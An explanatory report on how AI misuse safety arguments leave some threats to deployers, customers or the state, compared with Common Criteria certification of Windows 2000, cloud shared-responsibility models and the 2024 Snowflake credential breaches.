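# Who takes on the threats that AI misuse arguments exclude: duties passed to deployers, customers and the state

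## What happens to a threat when a safety argument excludes it

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal ones in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Carmakers, healthcare bodies and others have since adopted them, and the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to them in their safety policies.

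A misuse argument is a safety argument about deliberate harm. In it, a developer, the company that trains an AI model, argues that people who try to misuse the model add no more than a stated level of risk. The argument covers only some adversaries and routes to harm. An adversary it leaves out may still be able to open an account and use the model, so the threat may remain unless someone else deals with it. Security certification, cloud contracts and railway regulation all have established ways of assigning such work to another party.

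### A claim with conditions attached

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective might be to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The arguments explain why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective. The scope states which version of the system the case covers, who has access and how, how long the case holds, and which assumptions about the world it relies on without proving. Reviewers need the scope to judge whether those assumptions are reasonable. Buhl and colleagues add briefly that governments and downstream developers may also need it to address risks that the case does not cover, but this remark places no duty on them to do so.

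Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a misuse argument for an imaginary developer. Its top claim is that an AI assistant does not raise risk in some class of harm above a threshold T. Three claims support it:

- The assistant cannot add risk in that class except by helping novices along one particular pathway.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, help along that pathway will not push risk above T.
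- The safeguards will stay in place.

Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as refusal training, classifiers that block harmful exchanges, and account bans. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

The figure that the developer compares with T comes from a short calculation. Clymer and colleagues estimate risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

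where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer works out R for a world with the safeguarded assistant and again for a world without it. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. It reflects uplift, the increase in an adversary's chance of causing harm that comes from access to the model.

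The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. The developer pays a red team to get round the safeguards and adds the time this takes to the curve. If a novice using an unguarded assistant would reach a certain chance of success in ten weeks, and getting round the safeguards takes six more, the novice reaches that chance in week sixteen. Many novices will have given up by then.

Only novices' attempts count towards a, so the number of well-funded specialist teams in the world has no effect on R. The decision to exclude these teams rests entirely on the first supporting claim, and the example's only evidence for that claim is experts' assessment of capability test results.

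The full claim is therefore that risk stays below T if assumptions A1 to An all hold. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions for the calculation alone. One is that novices need at least two weeks to succeed, and another is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They say that some of the six are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. If an assumption fails in a way that understates the risk, the argument no longer supports any estimate of it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many organisations cannot by themselves secure the assumption that the model stays the same, because their applications run on another company's model and that company may change it without notice.

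Excluding a threat from a safety argument narrows the argument's claim but does not change the threat. Total misuse risk is the risk from covered adversaries plus the risk from excluded ones. When a developer reclassifies specialist teams from covered to excluded, the risk it compares with the threshold T may fall, but the total does not change.

Developers can still have good reasons to narrow a claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found that 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment of an argument about cyberattacks required about 99.3% confidence in each part. If the parts are independent and all of them must hold, fourteen parts at that level would give about 91% confidence in the whole. A developer that adds a claim for every further adversary can therefore end up with a broad conclusion that it cannot support.

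A narrow claim is most useful when it lists what it leaves out. NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011), a guide from the US standards institute, tells organisations to state which types of threat source their safeguards address and which they do not. At least one AI developer has fallen short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, describes a policy that acknowledges the many assumptions behind safety cases but does not list them.

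### Four outcomes for an excluded threat

An excluded threat is an adversary or route to harm that a misuse argument explicitly or implicitly leaves out. Four things can happen to it.

**The adversary gains nothing from the model.** A safety argument can leave out attackers whom the model would not help. The cyber argument that Barrett and colleagues examine includes the claim that the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards". This is the only outcome in which the model adds nothing to the danger. Showing that it holds requires evidence about the excluded group itself, since a test of what novices can do with a model reveals little about what specialists can do with it.

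When a safety argument excludes a threat, responsibility for it passes to another party, the recipient. For an AI model, the recipient might be a deployer (an organisation that builds the model into its own product or operations), a customer (anyone who buys access) or the state. Some transfers are hard to see because they are made through a number in the calculation. Clymer and colleagues mention that a developer might cite society's growing resilience, such as better-defended critical infrastructure, as a reason to lower D or p(t). A developer that lowers D for this reason is relying on infrastructure operators to defend against the threat, whether or not anyone has asked them to.

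**The developer knowingly bears the threat.** To illustrate risk acceptance, NIST describes the owner of a data centre in the north-eastern United States who accepts the risk of earthquakes because major ones are rare there. Safety engineers call the party that makes this choice the risk owner or duty holder, as Feakins and colleagues explain. A definition in NIST's glossary describes a response to risk as an "intentional and informed decision", and FedVTE, a US government training course, tells students to document an acceptance and base it on all the information they have. A shopkeeper who decides that shutters aren't worth the cost pays for his own broken window, but a developer that accepts a misuse threat is deciding mostly about harm to other people. They may bear the loss even though the developer is responsible for the decision.

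**An excluded threat is unowned when no party has agreed to deal with it.** This can happen because each party assumes that another is responsible. The example by Clymer and colleagues contains such a threat. It gives the developer a month to respond when somebody finds a new way round the safeguards, which is too slow for harms that take only a few days, and the paper leaves those harms to future work. That is reasonable for a research paper, but a developer that relied on the same argument to release a model would have to find someone to deal with them.

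If a developer's document excludes state-backed groups, for instance, any of the four outcomes could apply, and the reader needs more evidence to tell which.

### When a transfer is complete

A developer can easily write that a threat is somebody else's responsibility. NIST warns that transferring risk reduces neither the likelihood of a harmful event nor its consequences, so any reduction has to come from what the recipient does. A transfer is complete when the recipient has been named and told, is able to act, has agreed to take responsibility, and is checked.

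This test was assembled for this reference from rules in established industries and is not a published standard. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, uses a related idea called environment objectives, which state what a product's surroundings must achieve. All five of the test's conditions have counterparts in a 2013 European Union regulation on how railway organisations assess the risks of a significant change. The regulation calls the organisation that makes the change the proposer.

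| Condition | What it requires | Counterpart in the railway regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Named | A document identifies who is to deal with the threat | The hazard record identifies who is in charge of controlling each hazard |
| Told | The recipient knows of the threat and of its own part | A party that cannot control a hazard alone communicates it to another relevant party |
| Able | The recipient has the power and the means to act | Safety duties may not go beyond the recipient's responsibility and domain of control |
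| Agreed | The recipient has accepted the task | A hazard passes on only after agreement; failing that, the proposer must find a solution |
| Checked | Somebody independent has looked at whether the measure works | An independent body assesses the demonstration that the system meets its safety requirements |

If a safety argument excludes a threat without naming who will take it on, it repeats the flatmates' mistake on a larger scale. Naming "users" or "society" is not enough, because that identifies no particular person or office who can receive the message and answer it.

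The Boeing 737 MAX shows what happens when the recipient of a threat is not told about it, is less able to handle it than the safety argument assumes, and goes unchecked. The hazard was a malfunction rather than an adversary, but the argument was conditional in the same way. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor reported that it was pointing too high. Boeing classed an unintended activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it promptly. The aircraft's safety therefore depended partly on the pilots, but Boeing did not disclose MCAS in crew manuals, as Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* recounts.

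The pilots' ability to respond was also in doubt. Boeing assumed they would react within four seconds. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the condition catastrophic, and Boeing employees did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

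Boeing's tests would not have exposed the problem either. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigator, describes simulator trials that reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other alarms that the same sensor fault would set off. On three real flights, those alarms sounded and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Two of the flights crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

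Agreement matters even when the other conditions hold. Someone going on holiday leaves a note asking a particular neighbour to water the plants. The neighbour reads the note and has a watering can, but if she doesn't want to do it, the plants die while the traveller believes they are being looked after. The railway regulation guards against this mistake by allowing the party that passes on a hazard to regard it as controlled only when the other party has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution. A refusal is useful because it sends the problem back to the proposer while there is still time to do something else.

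Applying railway rules to misuse calls for some caution. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains. A person who finds one route closed will often try another, which a faulty signal cannot do. If anything, this difference is a reason to apply the test more strictly, since an adversary may look for the gap that each party has left to the other.

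A completed transfer of responsibility for a threat can also become outdated. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that developers may have to keep revisiting their assumptions and threat models as AI capabilities and threats change. A deployer that could handle misuse of last year's model may be unable to handle misuse of this year's, and its earlier agreement covered only the threat as the developer then described it.

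### Duty to act and liability for loss

A duty to act requires a party to address a threat before harm occurs, while liability requires a party to pay for the loss afterwards. The two can fall on different people. Suppose a tenant has the duty to test the smoke alarm. After a fire, the landlord's insurer pays for the building, and an upstairs neighbour who had no such duty and no insurance bears the loss of her furniture.

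Writing on risk often uses the word "transfer" for shifting either responsibility or liability. NIST's definition covers both, and its example is insurance, which moves the cost of an event without changing its likelihood. The European Union's regulation allocates duties and leaves civil liability to the law of each member state. *Risk Treatment and Security Controls*, a guide to information security, distinguishes the two more sharply, stating that parties can share responsibility for managing a risk but normally not liability for its impact.

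The five conditions apply only to the duty, not to who bears the loss. A customer may sign a contract that shifts the cost of misuse away from the developer but doesn't require the customer to do anything to prevent misuse. A deployer may also meet all five conditions and still fail to stop an attack, leaving the loss with a victim who has no contract with anyone.

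## How Common Criteria turns assumptions into duties for the product's surroundings

Like a misuse argument, a Common Criteria certificate holds only under certain conditions. A developer writes down what its product protects and against whom, then pays a laboratory to check the product against that description. If the product passes, a national certification body publishes the result. Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions behind their misuse argument, but Common Criteria also requires the developer to match each assumption with something that the product's surroundings must achieve. The scheme's maintenance board, CCMB, published the current rules in *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the first major revision since 2017.

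### From assumption to objective

Each product has a security target, a document that states the claim the laboratory tests. The developer usually writes it, and may take much of the content from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, such as operating systems.

The argument starts with a security problem definition, which can contain three kinds of entry:

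- A threat is a harmful action against something of value. One example in the standard is a skilled hacker who, for pay, copies confidential files from a company network.
- An organisational security policy is a rule that applies where the product will run, such as a national standard for generating passwords.
- An assumption is a statement about the product's surroundings that the security claim relies on. It may concern the building, the people or the network. Examples are that users will not write down their passwords and that the product will not connect to an untrusted network.

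The author then divides the solution in two. Product objectives state what the product must achieve, such as identifying every user before giving access. An environment objective might be to train all users before they start work. A tracing links the objectives to the problem definition. Every entry needs at least one objective, and every objective must link to at least one entry. Only some links are valid:

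| Entry in the problem definition | Can a product objective answer it? | Can an environment objective answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Yes | Yes |
| Organisational security policy | Yes | Yes |
| Assumption | No | Yes |

An assumption describes what the product needs from its surroundings, so an objective for the product cannot satisfy it. CCMB also forbids assumptions about the product's own behaviour. An evaluation is meant to test claims about the product, and the laboratory would have nothing to test if the developer could assume that the product worked.

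The author must also explain in writing why the objectives are enough. The standard's examples include an assumption that the administrators' consoles will be in a restricted area, and a matching environment objective to admit only administrators and the maintenance staff they accompany. The explanation for this pair is short, because keeping everyone else out makes the area restricted.

The explanation has to show that the objectives together counter each threat by removing it, making it less likely or limiting the damage. CCMB counts insuring an asset as limiting the damage, so an author could answer a threat with an environment objective that leads someone to buy insurance without anyone trying to prevent an attack.

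These rules apply only to what the developer includes in the problem definition. The standard does not govern how the developer arrives at that definition, although evaluation can help expose unrealistic assumptions. If the developer writes "users are not hostile" as an assumption, it must add an environment objective, which gives somebody a duty. But if it leaves hostile users out of the definition altogether, it needs no objective, and nobody may be responsible for the threat even though the tracing is complete.

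Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which reflect how thoroughly a laboratory examines a product. *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (Persson, 2024) reproduces a table from the standard showing that the developer does not need a problem definition at EAL1, the lowest level, but must provide one from EAL2 upward.

Some assumptions in a misuse argument would fit this procedure well. If a developer assumes that infrastructure operators have improved their defences, the matching environment objective is for them to do so, and the developer can then ask which operators it is relying on and whether they know. Other assumptions would not fit, such as the one in Clymer and colleagues' example that an attack takes a novice at least two weeks. Nobody can ensure that, so the developer cannot assign it as a duty and needs evidence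 for it instead.

### What the laboratory checks

The laboratory evaluates only the product. It treats the assumptions as true and takes for granted that the surroundings meet every environment objective. CCMB gives several reasons for not evaluating the surroundings. The scheme is suited to assessing how a company develops and produces a product, not the places where customers run it. Checking everything might also cost too much. In some cases another laboratory has already evaluated part of the surroundings, such as a firewall that an operating system needs.

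The author must also translate product objectives into a standardised vocabulary that is exact enough to test. Environment objectives can stay in ordinary prose because the laboratory will not test them.

The evaluator does check the paperwork about the environment, including the tracing, its justification, and the instructions for users and administrators. These instructions must fully reflect the environment objectives, and Persson's table includes an assessment of them at all seven levels. An evaluator can therefore object to a manual that omits a customer's duty, but does not check whether customers perform it.

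A successful evaluation supports the conclusion that the product and its surroundings together counter every threat in the problem definition, provided that the product meets its requirements and the surroundings achieve their objectives. If a customer ignores the objectives for the surroundings, the product is still certified, but the certificate no longer supports the conclusion that it is secure where the customer uses it.

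A component can also become part of the environment because its supplier will not release the source code or test results. The developer then places the component outside the evaluated product and adds an environment objective that it works as intended. The customer relies on a component that the laboratory has not examined, and may be no better able than the developer to examine it.

Duties can also move from the surroundings to the product. When a security target follows a protection profile, it may turn one of the profile's assumptions or environment objectives into an objective for the product. The developer then has to build the protection, and the laboratory has to test it.

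### The Windows 2000 certificate

Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 in October 2002. Microsoft had based its claim on the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), a set of requirements for operating systems from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The profile is for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. The NSA stated that the profile was not intended to protect against determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers, and that it did not fully address malicious developers or administrators.

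Well-funded attackers are therefore an excluded threat, and the profile gives nobody the task of stopping them. It has no list of threats for an objective to answer, because NSA derived its objectives from organisational policies. It does have seven assumptions, which it matches with three environment objectives:

| What "those responsible" for the system must ensure | Assumptions that the objective answers |
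|---|---|
| Delivery, installation, management and operation maintain the system's security objectives | Competent people manage the system; administrators are not careless, wilfully negligent or hostile; every connected system is under the same management and security rules |
| Security-critical parts have protection from physical attack | The computers are in controlled buildings; nobody can tamper with critical hardware and software; connections to peripheral devices stay inside those buildings |
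| Users protect their passwords and other credentials | Authorised users cooperate in a benign environment |

The last match is weak because protecting passwords does not make users cooperative. An accountant with a grudge can guard her password carefully and still copy the payroll. NSA explains how the profile's objectives carry out each organisational policy, but for the assumptions it gives only a table of matches. The 2022 rules would require an explanation of why protecting passwords is enough to uphold an assumption about users' intentions.

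Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) keeps all seven of the profile's assumptions and all three of its environment objectives. Microsoft also claimed somewhat more than the profile required by adding nine threats, including a hostile entity that imitates the system at logon to capture passwords. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, a page from a database of certification documents, includes an operating-system evaluation that similarly relies on a user who is "not willfully negligent or hostile".

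One assumption in the Windows 2000 security target limits the product to networks in which every other system is under the same management and follows the same security rules. The corresponding objective mentions only proper installation, management and operation, so whoever has to carry out this duty must go back to the assumption to learn what it means for a network. The evaluator also has to read both, because the developer and evaluator use the security target to agree on what to test.

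Microsoft's administrator's guide, *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security*, was written for people who already knew the product's security features. It repeats the network assumption and instructs the administrator to ensure that the environment meets it. *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the certification report from NIAP, the US certification body, restates the assumption for anyone considering the product. The administrator then has to compare the assumption with the organisation's actual network, and may have to persuade a manager to disconnect something.

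On other points, a careful reader of these documents would have found contradictions. The guide's introduction says that one chapter covers measures in the environment that need the administrator's attention. That chapter, Microsoft's *Chapter 4. External Security Measures*, is only a few sentences long and states that secure operation "does not depend on any requirements being met by the environment". Yet the security target has three environment objectives that "must be met". The chapter may use "requirements" in the scheme's technical sense, for statements in the standardised vocabulary, and it does refer the reader back to the assumptions. But an administrator who did not know that usage could conclude that there was nothing to do.

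The documents also disagree about users. The security target assumes that authorised users will cooperate in a benign environment. NIAP calls the environment "relatively benign", by which it means that every user has clearance for the level of information on the system. Its report then warns that users "are not expected to be trustworthy" and may try to bypass the controls. For a buyer worried about hostile employees, the report apparently expects a threat that the security target excludes.

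### Shapiro's criticism and the reply

In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a researcher on operating-system security at Johns Hopkins University, argued that the certificate told buyers much less than they might think, because an assurance level means little to a buyer who doesn't know which requirements the laboratory tested. He imagined a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. A program that very reliably paints it red could earn a high assurance level and still be useless to that customer.

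In everyday terms, Shapiro wrote, the profile's limits meant that buyers should not connect the system to the internet, use it for e-mail or install software from a developer they did not completely trust. The advice about the internet follows closely from the network assumption, because no company manages all the computers the system could reach there. The advice about software rests on the profile's incomplete treatment of malicious developers. Shapiro acknowledged that Microsoft had used the most complete profile then available for operating systems, and that commercial systems based on Unix, including Linux, were no better.

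Shapiro's second criticism was that an EAL4 evaluation involves a lot of paperwork and need not examine the software at all. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, showed that this was wrong. At EAL4, the evaluator must inspect part of the source code and search independently for vulnerabilities. NIAP also records that the laboratory ran Microsoft's automated tests on five configurations of Windows 2000 and added tests of its own. The evaluation gave buyers real evidence about the product, but only within the limits Shapiro had described.

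Jarvis largely agreed with him about those limits. The profile was not enough for a system on the internet, but Jarvis replied that nobody had claimed it was. He said buyers could compare the security target with their own needs, and that the scheme was not at fault if they looked only at the assurance level. Redmond magazine's *Security Advisor* (2003) likewise held that buyers still had to check a certified product against their requirements. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) called the certified system "securable" rather than secure.

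This reply is fair to the developer, Microsoft, which had stated the product's scope in writing, but it leaves a good deal to the buyer. Part of CCMB's case for independent evaluation is that many owners of valuable information lack the knowledge to judge security measures themselves. Jarvis concedes that a buyer who does not understand the profile will not understand a security target based on it. Reading an assumption about networks is much easier than inspecting source code, but the buyer still has to know that the assumption exists and recognise that an ordinary internet connection breaks it.

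Even plain words in these documents can mislead. The profile describes its environment as having a "moderate" level of risk, and a reader of Shapiro's criticism quoted this to him. Shapiro (2002) replied in *Windows 2000 declared secure* that the word was unfortunate. He explained that people in the Common Criteria community worried that assurance would look impossibly difficult, so they tended to modestly exaggerate what each level achieved.

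Microsoft's publicity did little to direct buyers to the certification's limits. The announcement by Microsoft (2002) described the certificate as covering the broadest set of real-world scenarios of any operating system, and did not mention the assumption of non-hostile users. But Microsoft's *Overview* for customers warned that certified products could still have vulnerabilities, and advised customers to compare products using the certification reports. The report in this case described users as untrustworthy. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) still quoted the network assumption to caution readers, this time about newer versions of Windows.

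The current standard places some of this burden on the developer by forbidding a security target from describing the type of product in a way that misleads buyers. CCMB's examples include a PC operating system that is secure only on a computer with no network connection, floppy drive or CD player, and a firewall that is secure only if everyone who can connect through it is benign. Windows 2000 does not match the first example exactly, because its security target allowed networks under a single management. The rule still addresses the risk that a buyer may rely on the name of a product type and never read the list of assumptions.

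### How complete the transfer is

Common Criteria does best at telling the recipients about their duties. The environment objectives appear in a published security target, and an evaluator checks that the manual reflects them. The two documents can still differ, as they did for Windows 2000. The administrator's guide, dated two weeks before the security target, lists an eighth assumption that the security target lacks, about hardware that lets only the evaluated security software start.

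The three environment objectives for Windows 2000 are less clear about who must carry them out. "Those responsible" could be an administrator, a building manager or a personnel department, and the objectives need work from all of them. A developer that sells to thousands of organisations cannot name individuals, but it could name a role for each duty so that customers would know who should receive it.

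Customers can fulfil some of these duties but not others. CCMB suggests that a customer who must limit outside access to an operating system could buy an evaluated firewall and configure it to do so. A customer could also write penalties into administrators' contracts, but these can only deter malicious administrators, whereas a firewall can block a route of attack. Some customers cannot meet the Windows 2000 network assumption at all. A company that exchanges e-mail with the public, for example, cannot control how the public's computers are managed.

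Customers don't have to agree to the environment objectives before the certificate is issued. CCMB describes the finished security target as a basis for agreement between the seller and a potential buyer, but the buyer sees it only after the evaluation. NIAP lists the participants in the Windows 2000 evaluation as Microsoft (both sponsor and developer), the laboratory and the validators. A buyer who dislikes the objectives can refuse to buy the product, but that may be a weak option when one company dominates the market, as a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure* argued about Microsoft's customers.

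The standard assumes that administrators are willing to carry out their duties. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) retains a note that administrators are typically assumed to follow the policies in the security target at all times, including those about the environment. This assumption is more reasonable for an operating system than it would be for AI misuse. A company that runs Windows carelessly endangers mainly its own files, so it has a reason to take the duties seriously. A deployer that neglects a duty to prevent misuse may endanger people it has no connection with.

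Common Criteria fails the last condition by design, because nobody in the scheme checks the customer's surroundings. Customers may arrange a check by other means, and Persson distinguishes the evaluation of a product from the accreditation of the whole system in which an organisation uses it. An organisation that accredits its system can discover that its network breaks an assumption, but it cannot learn this from the certificate. sec-certs' *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886* lists the certificate as valid from 2002 to 2012, and those dates applied whether or not a customer met the environment objectives.

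## How cloud providers divide security duties with customers, and what customers do with them

A cloud provider keeps running its product after the sale, so if customers neglect a security duty, it can change the product to make security no longer depend on them. Microsoft lacked this option with Windows 2000. Cloud providers still leave customers a lot to do, and they publish the division of security duties in a shared responsibility model.

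### Where the line falls

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, divides security duties with its customers under its *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which means protecting the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, which means protecting what they put there. Customers can leave some controls, or individual security measures, entirely to AWS, such as the physical protection of data centres. For other controls, each side does its own part. AWS patches its infrastructure and trains its employees, while customers patch the operating systems and applications they install and train their own staff.

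A customer's security duties depend on which service it buys. A company that rents a virtual machine through Amazon's EC2 service must update the operating system, maintain the software it installs and configure the firewall. If it buys storage through Amazon S3 instead, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, and the company only has to manage its data, choose encryption options and set access permissions.

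The industry calls rented machines infrastructure as a service, managed platforms platform as a service, and finished software such as web-based e-mail software as a service. A Microsoft employee, Simorjay (2017), in *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing*, described the division for all three:

| Duty | Rented machines | Managed platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the data centre | Provider | Provider | Provider |
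| Patching the operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Securing the network | Both | Mostly the provider | Provider |
| Managing identities and access | Both, with extra work for the customer on each machine | Both | Both |
| Classifying data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The customer keeps part of access management in every column. On rented machines, the customer's administrators decide who can sign in to the cloud account and to each machine. On a managed platform, they no longer manage the machines, but they still create users, assign roles and control access to the service. Their work is much the same with finished software.

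Providers and customers also share responsibility for access management tools. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. In the Microsoft service that Simorjay describes, Microsoft makes sure that MFA works, but the customer has to configure it. Microsoft lists accounts and access management among the duties that customers always keep. It now also has a version of the model for AI services.

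A customer that moves from rented machines to finished software hands most of its technical work to the provider but still decides who has access. An attacker with a working password may not need to break through any of the provider's defenses.

### Documents that spell out the customer's part

AWS tells customers to work out for themselves how its model applies to their systems. Security audits produce more exact lists.

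A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's report on a service company's controls, prepared under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Some of a provider's controls work only if the customer also does something, and auditors call the customer's part a complementary user entity control. For example, a provider may promise to close a user's account within an hour of a request. The customer still has to send that request when an employee leaves, so the provider lists sending it as a complementary user entity control.

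The auditor then concludes that the provider's controls are good enough if customers operate theirs. A Common Criteria certificate that relies on environment objectives is conditional in much the same way. The auditor tests whether the provider closes accounts on time when customers ask, but not whether any customer sends those requests. A customer that wants its own controls checked has to arrange this itself.

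A customer may also have to ask for the list. Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other organisations' data in the cloud, has an outside auditor produce a SOC 2 report at least once a year. Snowflake's *Security Addendum* (2024), which is part of its contract, lets customers have the report free if they request it in writing, and requires them to keep it confidential. A Common Criteria security target, by contrast, is public.

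FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, has a customer responsibility matrix. In it, the provider states for each required control whether the agency can leave it to the provider or must carry out some or all of it itself. An independent assessor tests the provider's side. The agency must assess its own side, and one of its officials must authorise its use of the service and accept the remaining risk. That official is therefore accountable for the customer's duties, although the agency is checking its own work. Under Snowflake's contract, which reflects this arrangement, the company supplies details of the customer's FedRAMP controls on written request, and the customer must arrange an independent assessment of its own responsibilities.

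Many commercial customers have a contract and a manual, but no authorising official or matrix. Perhaps nobody outside the customer's company will ask whether it has followed the contract and manual.

### The Snowflake breaches of 2024

On 30 May 2024, Snowflake disclosed that hackers were attacking its customers' accounts. By 10 June, Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm helping with the investigation, had notified about 165 organisations that hackers might have reached their data, according to Axios' *About 165 orgs may have been affected in Snowflake incident* (2024).

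Court documents later confirmed the scale of the thefts. The US Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* describes a group that used stolen logins to access the data of at least 165 customers between February and October 2024. The group took billions of records, including bank details, passport numbers and call histories, and threatened to publish them unless the companies paid. Krebs (2026), in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*, names Ticketmaster, LendingTree, Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus among the targets. One of the hackers, Connor Moucka, also admitted stealing the call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers. Markovic (2026), in *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*, reports that a former US soldier received a 70-month sentence for his part.

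The hackers signed in with stolen passwords, so they did not need to defeat Snowflake's own defences. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that malware had copied the passwords from computers that Snowflake did not own, in some cases as early as 2020. According to Mandiant, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2024), the passwords still worked because the affected customers had not changed them, turned on MFA, or limited sign-ins to approved locations such as an office network. Changing a password would have made the stolen copy useless, and the other two measures would have made it harder to use.

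Snowflake's published contract at the time made customers responsible for protecting their users' credentials. They had to keep credentials confidential, report suspicious activity, set suitable access rights, and have appropriate rules for password uniqueness, length, complexity and expiry. A separate clause required multi-factor authentication (MFA) and restrictions on network addresses, but only for data under heightened standards, such as the rules for payment cards and health records. Snowflake's own staff had to use MFA whenever they accessed the company's cloud environment.

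Malware copies a long password as easily as a short one, so a customer could have read its list of duties, chosen long passwords and believed it had done its part while still being exposed to theft. The duty to let passwords expire was more useful here, and a customer whose password had not changed since 2020 had probably neglected it. Customers agreed to these duties by signing the contract, but the person who managed a company's Snowflake accounts may never have seen the clause, since the company's lawyers may handle its contracts.

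Snowflake's customers also could not make MFA compulsory for all their users until about two months after the breaches came to light, when Snowflake gave administrators that power, according to ITPro's *New Snowflake security policies mean admins can now enforce mandatory MFA*. Administrators could already restrict the network addresses from which people signed in, a feature Snowflake had promoted in an earlier explanation of its shared responsibility model. It also wrote there that its guiding principle was to minimise customers' obligations, partly through secure defaults, which did not yet include MFA.

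The Justice Department puts the ransom payments at more than $2.5 million and the victim companies' losses at more than $9.5 million. The second figure excludes losses to those companies' customers, at least 100 million people, who had no say in whether anyone turned on multi-factor authentication.

### How common such neglect is

Simorjay writes that many organisations moving to the cloud wrongly assume that most security duties pass to the provider, but he gives no figures. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* names stolen credentials and misconfiguration as attackers' main ways into cloud systems. This is consistent with Simorjay's claim, since both often involve the customer's duties. But records of break-ins do not show whether the victims misunderstood their duties or understood them and put them off.

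Mandiant and Snowflake gave a more exact figure after analysing the accounts the hackers had used, finding that at least 79.7% had credentials that had leaked before the attacks. The sample contains only accounts that hackers broke into, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all Snowflake customers had left MFA off. Snowflake was well placed to count them, but declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many customers used MFA or how many still signed in with only a password.

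An attacker can succeed even if few customers neglect their security duties. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers and 98% of them turn on multi-factor authentication. Anyone who has the passwords of the other 200 can still get into their accounts, and a criminal with a long list of stolen passwords can try them all. The provider cannot know in advance which customers will neglect the duty, but it can be fairly sure that some will.

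### How Snowflake took the duty back

On 10 June 2024, less than two weeks after it disclosed the attacks, Snowflake (2024) announced that it was developing a plan to require customers to use controls such as MFA or network restrictions. Over the next two years it changed both its contract and its product:

| Date | Customers' duties under the contract | What Snowflake built into the product |
|---|---|---|
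| April 2024 | Protect credentials; use MFA for data under heightened standards | MFA available, but not the default |
| July 2024 | No change | Administrators can make MFA compulsory for their users |
| August 2024 | Use MFA and network restrictions for everyone who signs in | No change |
| October 2024 | Not compared here | MFA by default for people in new accounts |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | From January, also monitor for unusual activity | Compulsory MFA for people who use a password on Snowflake's own web interface |
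| August to October 2026 | Not compared here | Scheduled end of password-only sign-in for people, and of all passwords for programs |

Snowflake's contract gave customers more security duties. The August 2024 version of its *Security Addendum* made every customer responsible for MFA, whatever kind of data it stored. Snowflake's *Security Addendum* (2026) added the duty to monitor for unusual activity. It also narrowed the incidents that Snowflake must report to customers from breaches of "security" to breaches of "Snowflake's security". Snowflake must report these within 72 hours where feasible. A thief who signs in with a customer's stolen password has arguably not breached Snowflake's security, so the company may no longer have to notify that customer.

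Snowflake's product changes made security depend less on what customers did. Letting administrators require MFA helped only customers whose administrators did so. The default Snowflake introduced for new accounts protected customers who never changed their settings, but it did not cover older accounts, and some of the stolen passwords were four years old. Refusing password-only sign-in protects even customers who are unaware of their security duties. Snowflake described its more active role as a move from shared responsibility to "shared destiny".

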